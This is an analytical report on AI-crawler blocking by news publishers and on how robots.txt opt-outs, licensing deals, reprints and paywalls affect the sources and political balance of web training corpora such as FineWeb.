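Old copies from the Internet Archive show that the share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

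The share of reputable sites blocking GPTBot had levelled off by May 2024, when it was 52.7%, and was 52.5% a year later. Over the same year, the share blocking ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.0%, so much of the later change came from publishers adding crawlers to blocklists they already had. The paper's figures for the length of those lists are hard to use because they cannot both be true of the same group of sites. It reports that about a quarter of reputable sites block more than ten crawlers, but also that the median site blocked more than 25 by early 2025.

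In most of the snapshots, misinformation sites blocked PetalBot, the Chinese company Huawei's crawler, more often than any other crawler, including GPTBot. Their few blocks look more like routine attempts to keep out unwanted bots than a response to AI training.

Popular sites block more, and reputable outlets tend to be more popular, so popularity could explain part of the gap. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because the popularity rankings of reputable and misinformation sites that block diverge beyond roughly the first 10,000 websites. This evidence is weak because it compares the rankings of sites that block rather than the blocking rates of equally popular sites, and because only 45 misinformation sites blocked anything.

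Their closer look at the most popular misinformation sites suggests that popularity matters a good deal. Of the 14 they could inspect in the top 10,000, four (29%) blocked at least one AI crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general. Thunderbit (2026), a company that sells web-scraping software, found that 47% of 650 news sites in the same ranking blocked at least one. The gap between 47% and 29% is much smaller than the gap between 60% and 9%, but with only 14 misinformation sites, this could easily be due to chance.

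### Blocks that robots.txt does not show

To look for server-side blocks, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under a neutral name, then as ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, then under the neutral name again. They counted a site as blocking if it answered the neutral requests normally and refused the others.

| Name the server refused | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
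| ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Both | 16.9% | 9.8% |

There is no gap for ClaudeBot, the only one of the two names that Anthropic's crawler uses. A quarter of the misinformation sites refused it, although fewer than 5% blocked it in robots.txt. Counting only robots.txt blocks therefore overstates how open these sites are, at least to Anthropic.

The refusals may not reflect editorial policy. Of the 486 reputable sites that refused both names, 230 also blocked both in robots.txt, which is consistent with a deliberate choice, but only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. A hosting company or security service that rejects a standard list of robots would produce this pattern without the site's owner knowing. The team did not try GPTBot or CCBot and could only imitate ClaudeBot. The test therefore suggests that reputable and misinformation sites differ more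 in stated policy than in actual access for that one crawler, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for the others.

### Differences between countries

At the end of 2023, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. Overall, 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's AI token. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. With 15 sites per country, 20% is three sites, and a single site changes a country's rate by almost seven percentage points.

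The newer figures come from separate counts. *The Protocol Gap* covers Brazilian news sites, and Davis (2026) reports on its South African companion study in *‘Extraction without compensation’*. Tobitt gives separate American and British rates from Buzzstream's count of training crawlers. Thunderbit sorted its news sites by the country code in their web addresses.

| Country | Date | News sites | Block at least one AI crawler | Reported by |
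|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | November 2025 | National survey | 7.2% | *The Protocol Gap* |
| United States | January 2026 | 50 biggest | 81% | Tobitt |
| United Kingdom | January 2026 | 50 biggest | 77% | Tobitt |
| South Africa | May 2026 | 263 | 30.4% | Davis |
| Germany | May 2026 | 25 | 88% | Thunderbit |
| France | May 2026 | 15 | 80% | Thunderbit |
| United Kingdom | May 2026 | 15 | 67% | Thunderbit |
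| Italy | May 2026 | 13 | 54% | Thunderbit |

The two British figures, 77% and 67%, suggest how much the choice of sites affects the measured blocking rate, and the size of the outlets affects it even more. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* compares the South African figure with the Reuters Institute's, but the South African study includes community and independent outlets, while the Institute looked only at the most used sources in each country. Part of the difference therefore comes from publisher size rather than country. Brazil and South Africa can be compared more fairly because both studies cover a broad range of outlets, and South African sites block about four times as often as Brazilian ones.

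European Union copyright law probably encourages publishers who already want to object to AI crawlers, but it cannot account for most of the variation in blocking rates. Thunderbit attributes the high rates in Germany and France to this law. The EU's copyright directive lets developers mine text unless the owner has reserved the rights in machine-readable form, so a line in robots.txt may have legal force there. Thunderbit found 275 files that cite the directive by number, which is good evidence that some publishers had it in mind. But the directive also applies in Poland and Spain, where only 7% of leading news sites blocked Google's AI token at the end of 2023, against 60% in Germany. American publishers, which the directive does not cover, block about as often as German ones.

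### Why some publishers block

FT Strategies warns that identical robots.txt rules can result from commercial, legal, technical or editorial decisions, and the file doesn't record which. The evidence on motives comes from what publishers have told reporters and from what the blocking sites have in common.

Publishers say they block AI crawlers for financial reasons. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at The Telegraph, said publishers block because "there's almost no value exchange", since AI companies will not pay for the articles and send few readers back. Licensing deals are consistent with this explanation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other companies', and they attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements.

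However, publishers that sign deals do not always open their sites to AI crawlers. The Associated Press has an agreement with OpenAI and still blocks GPTBot, according to FT Strategies, which points out that a publisher can deliver licensed articles through a private feed. A block on GPTBot therefore does not prove that OpenAI lacks the text. It can also be unclear whether a particular site blocks crawlers. The Wall Street Journal allowed OpenAI's crawlers in September 2025 and July 2026, but Buzzstream's January 2026 count lists it as blocking every AI crawler. Either the newspaper changed its policy twice or one of the surveys is wrong.

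Partisan outlets have had fewer chances to license their content to AI companies. *AI companies freeze out partisan media* (Tani, 2024) reports that an executive at the conservative Daily Wire said no AI company had been in touch about licensing, and that someone at BuzzFeed said OpenAI had not sought a deal for HuffPost, BuzzFeed's left-leaning site. A publisher with no prospect of payment loses little by staying open, but some block anyway. The conservative Daily Caller had no deal and blocked AI crawlers, and HuffPost blocked all of them in Buzzstream's count.

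Publishers that block crawlers can also lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimates that large publishers lose traffic when they block AI crawlers. Davis reports that South African publishers who depend on Google for their audience feel they have little choice but to stay open. A publisher that wants to stay out of Google's AI summaries may have to leave ordinary search results too. All 70 publishers in FT Strategies' sample give Google's search crawler at least some access.

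The evidence that technical staff help explain who blocks is mostly that bigger publishers block more. According to Davis, the South African study found that blocking was largely confined to big, well-resourced publishers and attributed this partly to expertise. The overall blocking rate in the study barely moved in the five months to May 2026, from 29.7% to 30.4%. Anthony Katsur, head of the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, said at a London event in January 2026 that his organisation had found many typing errors and misconfigured rules in publishers' files, so some outlets that want to block are failing to. But lacking a robots.txt file is seldom the obstacle. Three quarters of Brazilian news sites have one, and fewer than a tenth of all sites use it against an AI crawler. Owners who have the file but don't block AI crawlers may not know about them, may not care, or may prefer to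 be found, and the counts don't show which.

Older kinds of publisher are more likely to block AI crawlers. The Reuters Institute found that at the end of 2023, 57% of print publications' websites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 48% of broadcasters' sites and 31% of those that began online. Newspapers and magazines have archives to license and, often, lawyers to protect them, so this pattern fits both the commercial explanation and the resource explanation.

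Ownership clearly matters in some cases. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes an analysis by Nieman Lab, a journalism research site, which found that many of the local titles restricting the Archive belonged to five companies. The analysis covers restrictions on an archive rather than on AI crawlers, but one head office can set both policies. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 26 reputable sites all went from partly allowing Perplexity's crawler to blocking it in July 2024. They take this as a sign that publishers follow the news about AI, since the crawler had just made headlines for ignoring robots.txt. The change could equally be one company editing a file that its titles share, a possibility they don't remark on.

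Owners do not always set one policy for all their publications. Axel Springer owns both Politico and Business Insider, but in Buzzstream's count, Politico allowed all 11 crawlers and Business Insider blocked them all.

Some partisan sites may stay open because they want models to learn from them. The Daily Wire told Tani that it allowed AI crawlers partly so that AI would not share "all of the same biases as the establishment press". But two other conservative outlets, The Washington Examiner and the Daily Caller, blocked them. Among the biggest sites in January 2026, Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report were fully open, but so was The Independent. The Daily Mail, The Telegraph and the New York Post were fully closed.

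Someone who built a website to influence models would leave it open to crawlers. None of these surveys separates out such sites, and an open robots.txt file can't identify them, because a neglected website looks the same. Neglect is the simpler explanation for most of the open misinformation sites, since they are less likely to have a robots.txt file at all, and those that have one rarely mention AI. The commercial motive has the most support, size and ownership have some, and the only evidence for the wish to influence models is one outlet's statement.

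### What the ratings measure

MBFC gives each outlet a single grade based on whether its stories are true, how well they are sourced, and how open the outlet is about who edits it. An outlet with named editors and a corrections policy is also more likely to have a web team and a lawyer. The factual-reporting rating therefore partly measures how professionally an outlet is organised, which could explain some of the link between high ratings and blocking.

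Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings depend on human judgment and mostly cover English-language sources. Labels for political leaning are especially open to dispute. Neil Patel, the Daily Caller's publisher, complained to Tani that AI companies were training their models only on "left leaning news sources". Tani described the publishers with OpenAI deals as ranging from centre-left to centre-right.

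The two academic studies both use MBFC's ratings and must share many outlets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. If MBFC systematically marks down a certain kind of site, both studies will contain the same error. The Twitter scale provides an independent check on political leaning, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that it agrees with estimates from Facebook data and from expert raters. It doesn't measure accuracy, so the evidence for the reliability gap still depends mainly on MBFC's judgment. The gap is too wide for a moderate number of wrong grades to produce, but its exact size is less certain.

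### Counting outlets instead of text

Every rate in this section gives a national newspaper and a two-person website the same weight. An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose there are 100 outlets with high ratings, of which 55 block, and 100 with low ratings, of which four block. A large outlet publishes 10 million words a year and a small one 1 million, and all the low-rated outlets are small. The effect on the available text depends on which of the high-rated outlets are the large ones:

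| High-rated outlets | High-rated share of all text | High-rated share of open text |
|---|---|---|
| The 55 that block are large, the other 45 small | 86% | 32% |
| The 55 that block are small, the other 45 large | 83% | 82% |

Both rows have the same blocking rates, but reliable reporting falls to a third of the open text in the first row and barely changes in the second. Reality is probably closer to the first row, because the biggest news sites block most. The Reuters Institute found only a slight difference by audience size, but all the outlets it compared were among the top 15 in their country.

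Counting outlets also treats each title's policy as a separate decision. If 50 local newspapers use one owner's robots.txt file, a survey counts one decision as 50 refusals, and its margin of error will be too small. A single licensing deal or policy change could reopen all 50 at once.

News is also a small part of models' training data. In the 2020 portion of FineWeb, outlets that MBFC rates high for factual reporting supplied less than half a percent of the tokens. Of such outlets, 55% block GPTBot, but to measure the effect on training data, researchers also need to know how much of these outlets' text was in the corpus and whether it is now missing.

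## Checking whether blocked text really goes missing

A newspaper that blocks every training crawler today may still have its articles in next year's training corpora. A crawler may ignore the block, a corpus builder may reuse pages collected before it, another website may carry copies of the articles, or the newspaper may have licensed them to a developer. These routes leave different traces, so researchers have to check each one separately.

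### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

The most direct test is to run a website, block the crawlers and read the server's logs. Liu and colleagues built two small sites. One site's robots.txt file used a catch-all rule to block every robot, and the other's named each AI crawler separately. The team linked to both sites from their own web pages so that crawlers would find them, then waited from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven respected robots.txt. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once and never read the file.

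Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a larger test at Duke University. They changed the robots.txt file on one busy university site every two weeks. The first version left the site almost fully open, the second specified a 30-second delay between requests, the third left only one directory open, and the fourth closed the whole site to all but eight bots, mostly from search engines. Under the full block, they scored each crawler by the share of its requests that went to the robots.txt file itself, which any crawler may always read, so a crawler that fetched no other page scored 1.

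| Crawler | Operator | Obeyed in Liu and colleagues' test | Score under Kim and colleagues' full block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 1.000 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 1.000 |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Yes | No result |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Yes | No result |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 0.043 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Did not visit | 0.202 |
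| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0.028 |

In both studies, GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed a full block and Bytespider did not. The results for Applebot differ, and Apple's documentation suggests a reason. If a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot follows Googlebot's rules. Kim and colleagues' file allowed Googlebot and didn't mention Applebot, so Applebot may have been following Apple's published policy when it fetched those pages. A publisher with a similar file would be admitting Applebot without knowing it.

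Partial blocks are less reliable than full ones. When the Duke site left only one directory open, ClaudeBot scored 1.000 and GPTBot 0.305. GPTBot may have been using an older copy of robots.txt, since crawlers don't read the file before every request, but the paper doesn't establish whether it was. Full blocks are safer for a researcher who wants to treat a block as a real barrier, though crawlers need some time to notice them.

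Kim and colleagues also report an average score of 0.771 for AI data scrapers under the full block. The average is weighted by how many requests each crawler made, and the crawlers behave very differently, so it doesn't mean that a typical training crawler honours 77% of blocks.

The only controlled evidence in the table for CCBot, the most important crawler for public corpora, comes from two small test sites. CCBot's output is public, however, so researchers can check its behavior on a far larger scale. They can use the archive's dated robots.txt files to find the month a site first blocked CCBot, then count the site's pages in the releases before and after. If CCBot obeys the block, the count should fall to zero. A few leftover pages may come from a subdomain that the publisher forgot to block.

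TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites, has a much worse figure. Digiday reports that TollBit found 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt rules. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* had put the share at 13.26% in the second quarter of that year, about four times an earlier level of 3.3%. TollBit profits when publishers conclude that robots.txt is not enough, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that its counts are wrong.

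The bigger problem is that the 30% figure combines many kinds of bot. ChatGPT-User, a retrieval crawler, had the highest figure, at 42%. PPC Land explains that TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, regardless of the operator's stated policy. OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will follow robots.txt, so these requests go against the publisher's wishes but don't break OpenAI's stated policy. They also don't show whether GPTBot follows robots.txt.

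The mix of bots was also changing. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by retrieval bots rose by around 33%. That shift would raise the average even if no bot changed its behaviour, but it can't explain the whole increase. If both kinds had started with equal traffic, retrieval bots' share of the total would have grown only from 50% to about 61%. The rest could come from more bots ignoring the rules, or from more publishers disallowing a bot that was already ignoring them.

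All of these studies depend on bots identifying themselves. In Kim and colleagues' logs, bots with recognised names made about 42% of page visits. The rest came from people and from software that does not identify itself, which cannot be reliably told apart in a log. Names can also be false, so researchers may blame a company for somebody else's scraping. The controlled tests therefore support only the conclusion that the declared training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably Common Crawl's, stay out of sites that fully block them. They can't show whether a developer buys text from someone who scrapes those sites anyway.

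### Text from before the block

Blocking a crawler doesn't remove pages from earlier crawls, so a newspaper that blocked CCBot in September 2023 can still have ten years of articles in FineWeb, which draws on crawls going back to 2013. An ordinary Common Crawl corpus lacks the newspaper's reporting since the block, so the gap starts small and widens each year.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu to measure how much older text comes from sites that block AI crawlers. Removing every site that blocked at least one crawler on a list of AI crawlers cut the corpus by 8%.

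A group of Swiss universities actually carried out such a removal for Apertus, its family of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group applied the January 2025 rules to all its web text back to 2013. The English corpus FineWeb-Edu shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens (about 8%), and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages, shrank from 47 to 45 trillion (about 4%). The multilingual losses were mostly in widely used European languages.

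The Apertus result is the same measurement as Fan and colleagues' 8%, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. Several people worked on both projects, the procedure is the same, and both papers end up with 4.5 trillion tokens of English text.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's estimate for FineWeb-Edu, over 20% of the text from before 2024, is independent and much higher. The two teams differed in almost every choice they made:

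| | Fan and colleagues | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
|---|---|---|
| Text examined | The whole of FineWeb-Edu | 25,000 page addresses per release, only from the million most visited sites |
| Years of collection | 2013 to 2024 | 2015 to 2023 |
| Which block counts | A block on any listed AI crawler | A block on CCBot |
| Date of the rules | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| What they checked | The site | The individual page address |

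Counting only CCBot should have produced the lower figure. Hernández-Cano and colleagues break down a set of removed English documents by crawler. About 65% of that text came from sites that blocked CCBot, compared with 83% for GPTBot and 42% for ClaudeBot. The set contains only about two million documents, far too few to be everything removed, so the proportions are more useful than the totals. If those proportions hold for the whole corpus, a CCBot-only count would reduce the 8% to about 5%, leaving a gap between 5% and 20% to explain.

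The choice of sites probably explains most of the difference. Popular sites block more, and a sample limited to the million most visited sites leaves out the obscure ones that supply much of a web corpus. Suppose the popular sites supplied a fifth of the text and 20% of their text was restricted, compared with 1.5% elsewhere. The restricted share of the whole corpus would be about 5% (4% from popular sites plus 1.2% from the rest), which would be consistent with both teams' results.

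The other differences have the same effect. Publishers had seven more months to add blocks. Checking individual addresses detects sites that block only their archives. Leaving out text collected from 2024 onwards raises the share, because by then CCBot had stopped collecting from many of the sites that now refuse it.

The 8% figure also depends on how the Swiss team decided which text to remove. They checked only the million English-language domains that supplied the most text, and kept everything from smaller ones. They also kept text from sites that had gone offline or had no robots.txt file. Both decisions lower the estimate. However, they removed text if the site blocked any one of eleven AI crawlers, which raises the estimate because some developers could still collect some of that text.

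Common Crawl can also keep supplying new text from publishers who believe they have refused. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues collected robots.txt files from about 580,000 popular domains in April 2024. They found 1,583 domains that fully blocked GPTBot but gave CCBot full access, including that of the academic publisher Elsevier. A developer whose crawler obeys Elsevier's block can still get the same pages from Common Crawl. The team also found 197,151 pages in FineWeb from sites whose written policies forbid AI training, which fits the earlier finding that robots.txt files and terms of service often conflict.

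Checking a single publisher is simple. FineWeb-Edu includes each document's web address and collection date, so a researcher can list a newspaper's articles by collection date and see whether they stop when the block begins.

### Paywalled articles in Common Crawl

In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archive contains full articles from paywalled news sites. Many such sites send the whole article to the browser, then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. CCBot does not run that code, so it receives the full text.

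Common Crawl replied that CCBot collects publicly accessible pages, does not log in to websites and does not use methods designed to evade access restrictions. Both accounts can be accurate, because if a server sends the full article to every visitor, CCBot can store it without logging in or bypassing anything. The two sides disagree about whether hiding text on the reader's screen counts as withholding it.

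Reisner also reported that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016, although publishers had asked for deletions. Common Crawl says deletions take time. Neither a paywall nor a deletion request is evidence that text is absent from the archive. Researchers can check by opening the stored copy of an article and comparing its length with what a non-subscriber sees.

### Copies on other websites

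Some passages from The New York Times remain in a corpus after nytimes.com is removed, because other sites reprint articles, quote them at length or copy them without permission. A site's robots.txt file applies only to that site.

Fan and colleagues measured this by searching for shared 50-grams, which are runs of 50 consecutive words or tokens. A match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence. They compared the original FineWeb-Edu with the compliant corpus, the version without sites that now opt out:

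| Source of the matching passage | Share of documents with a match, original corpus | Share of documents with a match, compliant corpus |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share of documents that match New York Times text fell by only a quarter in the compliant corpus. The number of matching documents fell slightly more because that corpus is smaller. It has 8% fewer tokens, and if it also has 8% fewer documents, the number of matches fell by about 31%. Either way, most of the documents that contained a passage from the Times were on sites that had not opted out.

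The reasons for the remaining matches differ by source. When the team read some of them, many of those for the Times were republished articles. The matching text for Medical Xpress had originally come from elsewhere, so blocking Medical Xpress doesn't remove the other versions. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly references to other websites, not copies of answers. The percentages alone don't show which of these three kinds of match they include.

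The test counts every document in the corpus that contains a matching passage, whether the document reprints a whole investigation or quotes one paragraph, so the figures don't mean that three quarters of the Times's journalism survives. If a newspaper had 100 articles and 300 other sites quoted one of them, removing the newspaper's own pages would take away 100 matching documents and leave 300. In that case 75% of the matches would remain, although 99 of the articles would be gone completely.

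To find out how much of a publisher's work remains, a researcher can take a sample of its articles from before the block, split each one into 50-grams, discard standard wording such as cookie notices, and search the compliant corpus for the rest. This gives the share of each article that survives somewhere in the corpus. That share would probably be high for news agency stories, which hundreds of newspapers reprint, and low for a local paper's report on a council meeting. If so, opt-outs would remove more original local reporting than national news, even if both kinds of publisher blocked equally often.

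Copies preserve facts better than they preserve sources. A blog that summarises a newspaper's investigation may keep the main finding but lose the caveats, and a partisan site may quote a paragraph from the investigation to attack it. A 50-gram search looks for exact matches, so it finds the quotation but misses the summary.

### Licensing deals

Several of the newspapers that admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others belong to groups with known OpenAI agreements. Axel Springer, which owns Bild, announced a partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and The Times of London, announced one in May 2024. Liu and colleagues also found that a small number of popular sites removed their restrictions on AI crawlers, probably after signing such deals.

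The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, announced a licence in May 2025 that allows Amazon to use its articles, including for training Amazon's models. Amazon's training data may therefore include recent Times articles that OpenAI's lacks, while OpenAI may have recent Wall Street Journal articles that Amazon's crawler could not collect.

How much text opt-outs have removed from training data depends on who is training the model. A university group that relies on Common Crawl loses the text of every publisher that blocks CCBot, and can't afford to license it. A rich developer can license the publishers it most wants, which have mostly been large, established news organisations. For that developer, the loss may fall mainly on mid-sized outlets that are big enough to block crawlers but too small to get a deal. Measurements on FineWeb describe the university group's situation much better than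 the rich developer's.

Researchers can look for licences in robots.txt files and company announcements, but neither source is complete. A robots.txt rule that admits one AI company and refuses the rest suggests a deal. The absence of such a rule proves little, since some publishers with deals, such as the Associated Press, keep their blocks in place. Company announcements name the parties but are often vague about how the content will be used. According to the Axel Springer announcement, its content will help train OpenAI's models. The News Corp announcement refers to displaying articles in answers and enhancing OpenAI's products, which may or may not include training. A licence for display alone adds no text to the training corpus.

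### What outsiders can learn about a closed developer's data

Apertus's developers published their data pipeline, so anyone can check which sites they removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their training data in comparable detail, so the remaining option is to test whether a finished model can reproduce text from sites that block its developer's crawler.

Cui and colleagues tested whether models had memorised text from 91 English-language domains that blocked all five of the AI crawlers they were testing. They chose sentences for which a Google search returned at most one exact match, to reduce the chance that a model had seen them elsewhere. They gave each model one sentence from an article and asked for the next. They tested 1,796 sentences from before 10 May 2023 on four closed models, and counted an answer as memorised if it scored at least 0.83 on a 0-to-1 measure of word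 overlap. Gemini 1.0 Pro reached that score 112 times, Claude 3 Haiku 95, GPT-4o mini 65 and Cohere's Command R 33. The paper's text gives a total of 382 for the closed models, but these four figures add up to 305.

This is weak evidence that developers ignored opt-outs. The prompt for the closed models listed the words that the next sentence had to contain and, after each failed attempt, words to avoid. A capable model could sometimes put the given words in the right order without having seen the sentence. The team tested its method on text that a model had and hadn't trained on, and found no false alarms, but that test used an open model and a different procedure, because closed models don't allow the same control over their output.

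A more basic difficulty is that every sentence given to the closed models was older than OpenAI's August 2023 announcement. If a model did memorise one, its developer could have collected the page while the site was still open to crawlers. Cui and colleagues add that data-sharing agreements and companies that resell web text could also explain the results.

A better test would use only articles that a publisher released after its block took effect, and would leave the target words out of the prompt. It would also need similar sentences that could not have been in any model's training data, such as unpublished drafts, to measure how often close matches occur by chance. If close matches were clearly more common for the published articles, that would be good evidence that the developer had them. The test would not show whether they came from the developer's own crawler, a reprint, a reseller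 or a licence.

A negative result would be even less informative. Language models can reproduce only a small part of their training text, and developers increasingly train them not to. Apertus's developers, for instance, used a training method that hides some tokens from the model so that it can't memorize long passages. A model that fails to complete a newspaper's sentences may have been trained on all of the newspaper or none of it. An outside researcher can show that a closed developer had a particular article, but can't measure how much of a publisher's work is missing.

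## Comparing the sources in older and newer corpora

Outsiders can compare the sources in older and newer portions of FineWeb, but not those in OpenAI's 2020 and 2025 training data. If careful outlets block crawlers and partisan ones mostly don't, careful reporting should make up a smaller share of the newer portions. A simple calculation of the expected change makes the measured figures easier to judge.

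### How far blocking should shift the mix

Suppose a group of sites supplies a share *s* of an old corpus and has a blocking rate *b*. A new crawl that obeys the blocks will keep *s* × (1 − *b*) of that text. Dividing by what all the groups keep gives the group's new share:

new share = *s* × (1 − *b*) ÷ (sum of *s* × (1 − *b*) over all groups)

Take an invented news corpus that is 60% neutral, 20% left-leaning and 20% right-leaning, and apply the rates at which the three kinds of outlet block GPTBot:

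| Group | Old share | Blocking rate | Words left, of every 100 in the old corpus | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 58.0% | 25.2 | 41.7% |
| Left-leaning | 20% | 19.6% | 16.1 | 26.6% |
| Right-leaning | 20% | 4.1% | 19.2 | 31.7% |

Right-leaning outlets supply slightly fewer words than before, but their share rises by more than half because neutral outlets have lost 35 words out of 60.

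The formula holds only if every group publishes as much as it used to and crawlers obey every block. It also requires *b* to be the share of a group's text that is blocked, but surveys count outlets. If the 58% of neutral outlets that block supplied 80% of neutral text, the neutral share would fall to 25% and right-leaning outlets would become the largest group, at 41%.

The blocking rates should also come from sites that were in the old corpus. A list of sites drawn from a recent crawl will miss many blockers, because sites that block CCBot tend to drop out of the crawl. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) measures this error with a sample of sites from Slovakia's domain registry. Of the sampled sites on a Common Crawl list, 2.94% had opted out, compared with 4.78% of those not on it. Opt-outs that didn't name CCBot were about equally common in the two groups, so blocks on CCBot probably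 account for the gap.

Finally, the formula applies to text from a fresh crawl. A developer who trains on equal amounts of text from before and after the blocks would get about 51% neutral news in this example, halfway between 60% and 41.7%.

### The same news inside a whole corpus

A general web corpus is mostly recipes, product pages, forums and so on. Suppose that the same news mix makes up 4% of a corpus and that nobody else blocks:

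| Group | Share of all text before | Share of all text after |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral news | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Left-leaning news | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Right-leaning news | 0.8% | 0.78% |
| Everything else | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Right-leaning news barely changes as a share of all text, while neutral news falls by more than half. If the other sites also blocked CCBot at 9.5%, the rate across the million most visited sites, right-leaning news would make up about 0.86% of all text and neutral news about 1.1%.

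Both calculations describe the same change. Blocking adds no text to the corpus, so the right-leaning share of news rises from 20% to 32% only because neutral reporting is lost. A headline reporting just that rise would wrongly suggest that partisan text had been added. The share of news still matters for topics that only the news covers. For every 100 words of neutral news, the old corpus had 33 words of right-leaning news and the new one has 76.

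### What changed in FineWeb between 2020 and 2025

FineWeb is well suited to comparing older and newer sources because Hugging Face removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. A page in the 2020 portion can therefore appear again in the 2025 portion. If duplicates were also removed between crawls, a later portion would lose every page that an earlier one already held, and the two would not be comparable. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, describes the original corpus as 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The documentation for the current version, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, lists additions up to June 2025 that bring it to 18.5 trillion.

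Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted FineWeb's domains by audience leaning, using the Twitter scale. Hyperpartisan domains supplied 27.7% of tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025.

In the same study, 18.5% of balanced domains and about 7% of hyperpartisan ones blocked GPTBot. If the remaining 72.3% of the 2020 text came from balanced domains, the formula gives a predicted hyperpartisan share for 2025 of 25.76 ÷ (25.76 + 58.92), or 30.4%. This is close to the result above, so blocking at the rates the study found is enough to produce a change of about this size.

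That falls well short of showing that blocking did produce it, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti introduce the FineWeb figures with the words "Without inferring causation". One reason for caution is that the prediction depends on choices that the paper doesn't settle:

| Assumption | Predicted hyperpartisan share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The calculation above | 30.4% |
| Blocks on CCBot, which collects FineWeb's text, are a tenth rarer than blocks on GPTBot | 30.1% |
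| Some sites already blocked CCBot in 2020, at the rates found for 2022 | 30.5% |
| Sites that block supply twice as much text as the average site in their group | 34.3% |
| The percentages refer to all of FineWeb, and the other sites block at 10% | 28.4% |

The assumption about site size affects the prediction most and is the hardest to defend, since big sites block AI crawlers more than small ones do. Some version of the formula would have matched any observed share from 28% to 34%.

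The denominator is also uncertain. Taken literally, the paper's wording means that hyperpartisan domains supplied 27.7% of all tokens in FineWeb. That is hard to believe, because the scale covers only domains that a sample of American Twitter users shared, and a few thousand of them would have to account for more than a quarter of a corpus drawn from the whole English-language web. The percentages more likely refer only to text from domains that have a score, and the 30.4% figure depends on that reading.

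The larger problem is that comparing 2020 with 2025 can't show whether the share rose before or after publishers started blocking. Balanced and skewed domains blocked CCBot at almost the same low rate in September 2022, so any change in the share before then must have had another cause, such as partisan sites publishing more or Common Crawl sampling them differently.

### Figures that do not fit together

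The 27.7% and 31.0% are only one of several sets of composition figures in the paper, and the sets conflict.

| Where the figures appear | Group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on political content, 2020 and 2025 | Hyperpartisan, left and right together | 27.7% | 31.0% |
| Results on news outlets, 2020 and 2025 | High factual reporting | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| Results on news outlets, 2020 and 2025 | Hyperpartisan right | 19.3% | 24.8% |
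| Results on news outlets, 2020 and 2025 | Hyperpartisan left | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| Discussion, before and after 2023 | Hyperpartisan left | Not given | Up 54.6% |
| Discussion, before and after 2023 | Hyperpartisan right | Not given | Up 43.5% |
| Discussion, before and after 2023 | Balanced | Not given | Down 11.3% |

In the results on news outlets, the hyperpartisan left and right together make up 38.2% in 2020 and 47.2% in 2025, but in the results on political content they make up 27.7% and 31.0%. Both sets of results compare the same two years, so they must use different groups of sites or different denominators.

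The figures for news outlets don't seem to be shares of the same total. If they were both shares of all FineWeb text, right-wing hyperpartisan sites (19.3%) would have supplied 42 times as much text as all highly rated outlets combined (0.46%), which include most of the large newspapers. The 0.46% makes sense as a share of the whole corpus, but the 19.3% makes sense only as a share of something much smaller, perhaps the text from outlets with a political rating.

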